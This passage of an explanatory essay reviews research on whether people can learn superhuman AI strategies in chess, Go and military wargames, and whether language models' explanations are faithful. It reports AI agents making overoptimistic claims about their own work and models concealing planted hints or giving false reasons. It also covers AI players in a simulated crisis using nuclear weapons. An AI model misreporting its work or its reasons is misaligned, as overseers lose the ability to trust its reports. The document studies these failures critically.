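4. They compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lesson from a stronger player might help.

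This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. For the concepts shown in the paper, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes raised the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of ordinary self-play.

The last filter compared each concept with human play. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in which its activity varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from each set's directions separately, using the same number from both. A concept missing from human games should be harder to rebuild from the human directions, so they kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it more accurately however many were used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

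"New" here means that grandmasters' games produce this pattern in AlphaZero's network less readily than AlphaZero's own games do. A player could still have had the idea without using it in the sampled games.

An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022), found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, which had trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found less overlap with human concepts in the deeper layers of another chess network, one of grandmaster strength. Concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. Human concepts evidently describe the deeper layers less well, though this alone does not show that those layers contain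 ideas worth learning.

### Four grandmasters and their scores

All four players in the study held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. The study had three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept, without being told that the puzzles belonged to groups.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
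3. The player solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases. An answer had to match AlphaZero's move to be correct, and *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023 preprint) reports that the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This makes the test stricter than most task prediction tests, which score only the answer.

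| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, apparently because it does not allow for the missing puzzle.

### A bishop's detour

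In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster brought a white bishop into the game by moving it straight to a useful square near the centre, as textbooks recommend. AlphaZero moved it further forward, where Black could chase it away by pushing a pawn one square. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

The detour has a lasting effect, though it seems to achieve nothing, because pawns cannot move backwards. Black's pawn had been part of the shelter that the king now moves behind. A few moves later, after an exchange in the centre, Black moves a knight and uncovers an attack on White's queen. Most players would save the queen, the most powerful piece. In AlphaZero's line, White instead captures the knight with a pawn, Black takes the queen with a bishop, and White takes the bishop.

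White has given up its queen, which players value at 9 points, for two pieces worth 6 together. White gets no quick checkmate in return, but keeps bringing out pieces while Black's king stays exposed. Schut and colleagues report that White is better in the final position, but would be losing if Black's pawn were still on its original square.

The bishop's detour is like Blue 2's trip to the ford. Both look like wasted movement and matter only because of what they make the other side do. Comparing the position with and without the pawn move shows that the sacrifice depends on the detour. Replaying the bridge battle without the trip would test the feint in the same way.

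In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move, preparing to give up a pawn in front of White's king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn push "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of the four new ones afterwards.

The grandmasters praised the ideas as clever and in some cases new, and one found a position "very complicated" and hard to know how to handle. Comments, like ratings, are better evidence of appreciation than of understanding, but here the scores support them.

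Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They also mapped how the concept related to ones people had already labelled, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links only hint at what the concept is. A grandmaster may be able to use such an idea in play without being able to state it, but a commander has to put a plan into words before anyone else can carry it out.

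### How much four players can show

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and its results don't support a stronger claim. If the lessons had no effect and scores could only rise or fall, all four players would still improve by chance in about one in 16 such studies. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle.

Much of the total improvement comes from the player who began with no correct answers. That player's score could not fall, and if the player was unlucky with the first set, it would probably have risen on the next without any lessons. The other three players together went from 13 correct answers out of 40 to 19 out of 39, or from 33 to 49 per cent. The margin of error on that difference is about 21 points, so chance could explain it.

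The paper also reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which is too small to fit its other results. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Whole-puzzle changes that fit these figures give a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not about seven as the reported error implies, which makes the evidence respectable but far from overwhelming.

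Practice is a more serious problem than luck. By the last phase, the players had learned that the answer was often a quiet move that broke the usual principles, so they could have scored better by distrusting their first choice, without grasping any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely with top players, who routinely look for moves that aren't obvious.

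A control group of other grandmasters could have settled the question. They would have studied AlphaZero's lines from random positions for the same length of time and then taken the same final test. If they had improved just as much, it would have meant that the original players were learning AlphaZero's general style. The researchers used a similar control for their student networks, training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but did not use one for people.

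Student networks trained on a concept's prototypes also improved more on random positions than networks trained on random positions did, so their gains were not entirely specific to that concept. The prototypes seem to have been good teaching material in general, so a grandmaster's gain might also be partly general. Such a gain would still be useful to a player and count against the claim that people cannot be taught a machine's creative strategies, but it would not show that the player had learned the concept the researchers found.

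### What happened to professional Go

The evidence from Go covers far more players but doesn't come from a controlled experiment. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the program's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. AlphaGo's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it.

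In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues compared more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have played. The professionals' decisions improved significantly after such programs appeared. Moves that broke with all earlier recorded play also became more common, and a larger share of them were good. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

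Sources disagree about how much players have improved. *Computers and chess masters* cites work by Choi and colleagues in which move quality was fairly stable until a free program appeared in 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points. Younger players gained more. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player TuesdayBornWhale (2025) argues that the data in the 2023 study show only a minimal effect on human performance.

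### Seeing the moves and seeing the analysis

Go players first saw only AlphaGo's moves. From October 2017, they could also use free programs such as Leela Zero, with teaching tools that showed several candidate moves, each side's chance of winning and the likely continuation. Players could try a different move and see how the program would exploit it. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used these two stages to find out which kind of information helped.

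They measured the gap between a player's move and the program's:

gap = program's estimate after its own move − program's estimate after the player's move

If the program's move would leave a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's move leaves 49 per cent, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points across 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020.

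The gap barely changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, but it narrowed clearly once the free programs were available. Something else that changed in those years could have caused this, so Shin, Kim and Kim looked for professionals who couldn't study with the programs. South Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military. A player on a base could enter at most one tournament a month, and had neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to use the programs.

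The serving players did not improve. After the free programs came out, players with access reduced their average gap by 0.28 points per move more than the serving players did (standard error 0.09). In the AlphaGo-only period, the extra reduction was 0.08 points (standard error 0.13), which is indistinguishable from zero. Military service itself does not seem to explain the difference, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match, made moves of about the same quality as those who did not.

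Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that the players learned from the AI's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the AI's reasoning. The public had only a limited number of AlphaGo's games, including 50 that it played against itself, whereas the free programs could analyse any position a player chose. Part of the improvement may have come from unlimited examples and quick feedback on the player's own mistakes.

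The Go tools did not give reasons in words either. They showed, for example, that a move would lose 3 points and how the game might continue, but players had to work out why, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's lines. In both chess and Go, experts seem to have learned from worked lines of play without any written explanation, though Go players could also try alternative moves and see the results. Schut and colleagues suggest adding that option to their own lessons.

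### Copying a move and understanding it

A player can narrow the gap without learning anything, so good moves alone are not evidence of understanding. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program during an online tournament match. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in the other 51 matches of her career. Shin, Kim and Kim use this case to show that their measure can detect cheating.

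Players can copy a Go program's moves from memory without cheating. Every game starts from the same empty board, so similar positions recur in the opening. A player can memorise the program's answer to a common arrangement of stones in the corner and play it for years. If an opponent replies unexpectedly, the memorised sequence no longer helps, but a player who knows that the move was meant to build influence towards the centre can look for another way to do that.

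Go players have improved most in the opening, where the program's moves are easiest to copy. Shin, Kim and Kim found that the gap in quality between human moves and the program's shrank in the first 50 moves of a game, but they saw no such drop between moves 51 and 140, where the gap was widest. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), which analyzes 749,190 moves, also reports the largest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with the program's suggestions. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes a steep rise in agreement since 2017 and proposes that people may be copying the machine's solutions and passing them on.

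Players may have understood new principles that apply mainly when the board is nearly empty, so the pattern does not prove that they only copied. Shin, Kim and Kim also suggest that the middle of the game may be too complex, and vary too much from match to match, for anyone to find general lessons in it.

Originality doesn't reliably show understanding either. A player who makes a move new to the record of human games may have invented it or may have just seen it on a screen. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied professional matches from 2003 to 2021 and found that knowledge advanced while diversity fell. This is compatible with the rise in new moves, because hundreds of players can adopt the same new move. Similarly, military staffs that all studied with one planning tool might produce plans that were unfamiliar to older officers but very similar to one another,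 and an enemy with the same tool could anticipate them.

A better test would include similar-looking positions in which the program's usual move is a mistake. Players who had only copied the move would probably still play it. Researchers could also have the opponent reply poorly and see whether the player can take advantage of it. The grandmaster study comes closer to such a test than the Go records do, because its final puzzles were new and the players had to explain their thinking. But it did not include positions that looked like a concept's prototypes and needed a different plan, so it could not show whether the players knew when not to use the concept.

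### From the board to the wargame

Planners could use the design of the grandmaster study almost unchanged, with battles in place of puzzles and a control group that studied randomly chosen machine victories. Testing whether a weaker AI can learn the ideas first also seems practical, since this could filter out most of the unteachable ones before officers spend time on them.

Answers would be much harder to mark in a wargame than in chess. AlphaZero plays by the real rules of chess, so when its line gives up the queen, any strong program can check whether White is better. In a wargame, an officer could apply Blue 3's impossible river crossing to six new rivers and score full marks, because the simulator that marks the answers contains the same error that allowed the original crossing.

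Chess players also see the whole board, and nothing depends on chance. AlphaZero evaluates each position assuming that the opponent sees the same board and will find the best reply, but human players, as Schut and colleagues point out, may exploit an opponent's limited skill, time or energy. A network would have to keep track of what Red believes, as well as where the units are, to represent a feint such as the trip to the ford as a concept.

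Applied to wargames, the test for novelty would lack data. Schut and colleagues could compare AlphaZero's play with many years of grandmaster games played under the same rules. Few armed forces have thousands of human-played battles recorded in the simulator where the AI trained. With only a few dozen, almost any machine plan would look new, including some that experienced officers know well and have good reasons to avoid. The officers would have to judge novelty themselves, preferably before learning whether the plan had won.

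Copying would also help officers less than it helps Go players. A Go player can reuse a memorised opening because every game starts the same way, but real battles differ from the start in terrain, forces and weather. Officers also get much less practice than the players in these studies. A professional player can test a new move in a tournament within days, while an officer may never fight a battle that tests the lesson.

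## When a language model writes the explanation, and when commanders might act without one

The grandmasters and Go professionals saw a machine's lines of play and had to find the reasons themselves. A language model can supply reasons in seconds, in words officers already use, but those reasons may be false. Some military writers argue that commanders should learn to act without an explanation.

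### How COA-GPT writes a plan

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a planning tool that they built at the US Army Research Laboratory around OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. It works in six steps:

1. The planner enters the mission, the terrain, and the type and position of every unit. A version with GPT-4 Vision also takes a satellite image with the forces marked on it.
2. The prompt adds short extracts from military doctrine, such as a list of forms of manoeuvre.
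3. The model writes one or more COAs. Each has a name, an overview of the strategy and a single order for every friendly unit, either to advance to a point on the map or to attack a particular enemy.
4. Software draws the orders as arrows on a map, which the planner sees with the name and the overview.
5. The planner chooses a COA and comments on it in ordinary language, and the model writes a new version.
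6. Once the planner approves, the software plays out the battle several times and reports the score and the losses.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the tool in a militarised version of StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. One plan, "Operation Multiple Bridges", was to secure several crossings before concentrating on the objective.

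To keep the comparison fair, the model received the same two comments on every plan. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's. The second was to send only the scout to one of the bridges and split the remaining ground forces into two groups, which would advance on the enemy's artillery. Average scores rose after the comments, but the second comment is almost a plan in itself, so part of the improvement is due to the person who wrote it.

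The best version scored on average 3.4 per cent below a human expert, who could give new orders throughout the battle. The tool's plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest the losses were higher because each unit keeps its first order until the battle ends. Each average covers 50 battles but only five plans, and the enemy mostly defended fixed positions, so the scores are weak evidence of how the plans would do against a commander who adapts.

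The prompt also tells the model to explain why each plan is feasible, suitable and acceptable, where "acceptable" means that the advantage gained justifies the cost and risk. It does not give the model the option of answering that a plan's cost is too high. The template puts the overview before the orders, so a model that follows it argues that the plan will work before writing what any unit will do. Goecks and Waytowich did not compare the overviews with the losses, or test whether reading the overviews helped officers understand the plans.

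### Explaining its own plan or another system's

COA-GPT's overview describes a plan that the same model wrote. Such an overview may not match the orders, as when it describes a feint at the northern ford but the orders send all six Blue units to the bridge. An officer can catch this by looking at the map. The overview may also misstate why the model chose the plan. The model might favour the ford because its training data contain many stories of feints, yet write that the woods there offer good cover. An officer can check whether the woods offer cover, but can't see whether the stories influenced the choice.

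A staff could instead give a language model the COA trace of a battle fought by another system, such as Blue's policy, and ask it to narrate the battle. Because the language model did not choose the actions, it can rely only on the trace and on what it has learned about how players usually act, so it may describe an unusual strategy as a familiar one.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, observed this in a simulated rescue mission. Some agents cleared rubble and treated victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. The researchers had written the agents' rules, so they knew each agent's strategy. They then chose moments when both kinds of agent would make the same move and asked GPT-4 to explain that move.

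GPT-4 tended to interpret the agent's behaviour as a rescue attempt. When the agent was really exploring, GPT-4 identified its strategy in none of 20 cases, even with examples of the agent's behaviour. When the researchers instead gave it the relevant branch of a decision tree trained to imitate the agent, it identified the strategy in 90 per cent of cases, but the agent's exact goal in only 35 per cent. Without the tree, it also failed almost completely on agents that ignored rubble and victims and walked a fixed route.

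A newer model would have the same difficulty with the six-line trace of the bridge battle, which fits both a feint and a blunder. A model that tends to interpret play as competent will probably report a feint. Its explanations are therefore least reliable for strange plans, the ones officers most need explained.

Twenty-nine participants also used the explanations to predict an agent's next move. Their odds of being right were 14 times as high with explanations based on the tree as with those based on examples of behaviour. They showed no significant preference between the two, though, and couldn't reliably spot false statements. In interviews, some said an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it might fit another agent. A panel of officers who only rated narrations might also accept explanations that don't fit the agent.

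Training can make a language model better at explaining other agents' decisions. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this using feedback from AI. People and language models predicted the agents' decisions more accurately with its explanations than with those from models trained by earlier methods.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are faithful

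Models explaining themselves do better than their critics might expect. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The researchers express this as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

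gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80 to 86 per cent would be a gain of 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 points, from 34 to 31 per cent for one family of models. The models therefore seem to have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, but any capable model could have provided most of the benefit. An outside narrator can do well when the considerations are familiar, as in a medical questionnaire, but can do badly when they are unfamiliar, as with Zhang's exploring agents.

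Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight into four men, and its explanation was a principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve. An officer who had accepted the principle would have predicted that the car would drive straight again.

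Other tests give less favourable results. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models that used a planted hint disclosed it in well under 20 per cent of cases. Mayne and colleagues object that newer models use such hints less often, which makes the test less informative. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that each test measures a different aspect of faithfulness, so conclusions vary with the test.

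Many models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered by restarting the model 50 times from that point. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two almost identical remarks about checking for its own mistakes. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Language models that read the chains were poor at picking out the steps that mattered. An officer looking for the decisive sentence in a planner's reasoning could also easily choose the wrong one. These were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

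A model's stated reason for rejecting an alternative can be false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models to choose between short profiles and say what a rejected one lacked. In about 32 per cent of the specific answers, the rejected profile contained the fact that the model said was missing. When the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one set of tests, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not hold with other models or with more options.

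Using a larger model doesn't reliably make explanations more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling in size raised faithfulness by 12 percentage points, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading companies' models.

### Good advice that the player does not follow

A model can also write a sound strategy and then play differently. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, studied language-model agents that write down lessons as they play. In one game, the player builds walls to trap a cat before it reaches the edge of the board. One agent had already written that it should close gaps shared by several escape routes, but it waited until the cat was one step from the edge, blocked a single cell and lost. It added to its notes, and in the next game the cat escaped through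 the same cell.

Another agent, playing a small version of Othello, wrote that the key question was which move would let it keep playing. It soon ran out of legal moves, had to pass twice and lost by 25 discs to 11. This example is weaker because the position may already have been lost when the agent wrote the note. Guo and colleagues chose these cases from their records to illustrate failures, so the cases do not show how often agents ignore their own advice. However, the agents' measured play did not improve steadily, while all nine people who played the cat game got better at cutting off the cat's escape routes.

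This gives a staff reason to check whether COA-GPT's overview matches the orders. The check is quick when each unit has one order, but it would take much longer for Blue's policy, which issues 4,320 orders.

### Testing explanations by experiment

An AI system can also run experiments that could show its explanation is wrong. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents an empty file and access to a game, and asked them to write a program that could play it. The finished programs played without a language model. While writing them, the agents investigated problems by proposing an explanation, testing it and deciding what to change.

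In one game of Civilization, five newly built groups of settlers vanished. The agent blamed enemy attacks and built escorts, then tried escorts again when the first attempt failed. A line in the game's log then showed that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food. The agent changed its rule for building settlers, replayed the game and saw a new group survive. Many readers of a battle report would have accepted that the enemy killed the settlers, and only the failure of the escorts showed that this explanation was wrong.

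In the two Civilization sessions that the researchers read in full, agents revised or rejected their explanations in 26 per cent of the 158 investigations. Although the explanation about the settlers was right, the program won only 2 of its 16 final games. Agents' closing claims about their programs were also too optimistic. In a simpler dungeon game, 18 of 21 of these claims exceeded the program's score on new levels.

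In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated similar experiments on language models. One model misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating agent tested whether the names "max" and "min" were causing the error by changing them to "a" and "b", and the error then appeared once in 30 attempts. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped an AI predict the effect of such edits better than it could from the conversation alone. An analyst could test COA-GPT in a similar way by removing the woods from the terrain description and checking whether the model still chose the ford.

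To answer some questions about a strategy, researchers need to experiment on the game as well as the player. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, both played by AI. The players avoided war, and avoided it again after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes occurred only when the designers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

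Other writers had blamed escalation on training data full of coercive strategy. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives caused it instead, but they ran each version only a few times and can't tell which theory is right. Kenneth Payne's earlier games, in which 95 per cent of simulations involved tactical nuclear use, had also set goals and offered players a menu of moves. If Red had written that a strike was the only way to end the dispute, that statement would have fitted either theory. Researchers could separate the causes by running the game many times with and without a goal, with and without a menu, and with several models.

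### The argument for acting without reasons

All these experiments take time, and in a fast battle a commander may not have it. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that armed forces should prepare for this. Andrew Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer at US Army Cyber Command. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will far surpass people at strategy in some complex domains.
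2. The more creative a strategy is, the harder it will be for commanders to understand at first.
3. An AI may offer an explanation that is plausible and comforting but false, and nobody will have time to check it.
4. Commanders who reject every plan they don't understand may lose to an enemy who accepts such plans.
5. Trust should therefore rest on agreement between independently developed AI systems, and disagreement between them should call in a human.

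Their opening example is Ulysses S. Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant cut his army loose from its supply lines and marched deep into enemy territory to attack the city from behind. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected a disaster but followed orders, and the city fell.

Sherman understood Grant's plan, though. He could say exactly what he thought was wrong with it, and the two men disagreed about the risk. The example therefore shows that a good plan can look reckless to an expert, not that an expert can't understand it. People also remember this plan because it worked.

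A plan's creativity is often a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. A feint can surprise everybody and take one sentence to explain, while officers got lost in the matrices that laid out CADET's conventional plans. Hill and Blair offer no measurements, and their other examples, such as AlphaGo's 37th move, come from games. The grandmaster study gives some evidence that people can learn a machine's new ideas. This suggests that some plans would no longer seem alien if officers studied them before a war, though it does not contradict a claim about *immediate* comprehension.

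Research on models' stated reasons supports the warning about comforting explanations, but it doesn't justify giving up on explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations they tested helped on average, and that most were not badly misleading.

### What agreement between systems is worth

Hill and Blair base their remedy on artillery practice, in which guns fire only when independently calculated firing data match within a set tolerance. The comparison works if the AI systems make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each of three systems recommends a disastrous plan in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors were unrelated, all three would do so together in one case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each system's errors came from a fault in a simulator they all trained in, all three would fail together in at least 50 cases in 1,000.

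Systems that share a fault would probably also choose the same bad plan. Three systems trained in the simulator with the impossible river crossing might all send Blue 3 across the water, and their agreement would make the plan look safe. Different companies' systems can share errors too. Mayne and colleagues saw similar behaviour from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the dilemma in which GPT-5.2 gave its misleading principle. One case does not show how common such overlaps are, so a staff would need to measure them before trusting a consensus. Payne's 95 per cent could likewise reflect the design of his game.

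Firing data also have one correct answer, whereas a battle may have several good plans. Two excellent systems could disagree because one recommends the ford and the other the ridge. A brilliant plan that only one system finds would fail the test of consensus, as Grant's plan would have if it had needed Sherman's agreement. When the systems disagree, Hill and Blair would bring in a human, who would need reasons to choose between the plans. They compare disagreement to a first shell that misses, which gunners use to correct their aim. Gunners can do this because they see where the shell landed, but a conflict between two plans doesn't show what a good plan would be.

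Having each system attack the others' plans might be more useful than having it produce its own. An unusual plan could then survive if no other system found a way to beat it. The systems would still need different simulators, or they would all miss the same faults.

Simulation can provide evidence without an explanation. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that generates operational plans, stress-tests them in a detailed simulation and uses the scores as feedback. Such scores apply only to the conditions tested. In Huang and Xiao's study, the newest model's Civilization programs won all 48 games under the conditions they were built for, but 74 per cent of the games that reached a result under seven other conditions. They did worst against a second opponent.

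### Why a commander may need reasons

A commander's orders state an intent so that subordinates can adapt when events don't follow the plan. If the Red reserve turns back early, Blue 3's officers can decide sensibly only if they know that the crossing depended on the reserve being away. They could not learn that from agreement among three AI systems. The systems could produce a new plan, but the officers might be out of contact with them by then.

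Commanders also have to answer for what they order. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, and a commander can't weigh an advantage that nobody can describe. A high score can't replace that description, and it may leave out the harm to civilians altogether. COA-GPT's test gave points for crossings and enemy losses and subtracted them for retreats and friendly losses, but it didn't count civilians. *WARBENCH* (2026) criticises the habit of judging such systems mainly by tactical success and calls for tests of the legal and ethical limits on them.

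Park and colleagues list poor explainability, along with weak security and robustness, among the problems that still limit AI in critical military missions. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that values language models in decision support only as aids to human operators. Wargame designers also have their own reason to want explanations. Cohen points out in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026) that professional wargames investigate processes more than results, so a winning plan without an explanation would leave out much of what the game was meant to investigate.

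The reply is that commanders already act on advice they can't fully check, such as weather forecasts, intelligence from sources they will never meet, and specialists' calculations that they could not repeat. Hill and Blair say that the military has always based trust on results, and that Sherman obeyed Grant because he knew and trusted him.

That is a fair description of military life, but a new AI planner differs from those advisers. Forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, and have done so thousands of times. Sherman could question Grant, who would share the consequences of a mistake. A planning system may have no record outside simulation, and an update can change its behaviour. The Air Force's DASH tools gave fast advice that was sometimes subtly wrong, and battle managers could not have used a good average to work out which recommendations to reject.

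Commanders need to know why the plan should succeed and what would make it fail. Analysts can establish much of this by changing the enemy, the weather and the simulator and replaying the battle, even if Blue's policy stays opaque. Commanders don't need to know what happened inside the policy when Blue 2 turned back, just as they don't need to know how a forecaster's computer works.

The time available then matters a great deal. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis, in which leaders slowed their decisions by questioning an AI's logic. They treat the delay as a drawback but don't say whether the AI's advice warranted the questioning. An officer facing incoming missiles may have only seconds and will have to rely on tests that others made beforehand, while a staff planning a river crossing for next week can spend a day trying to make the plan fail.
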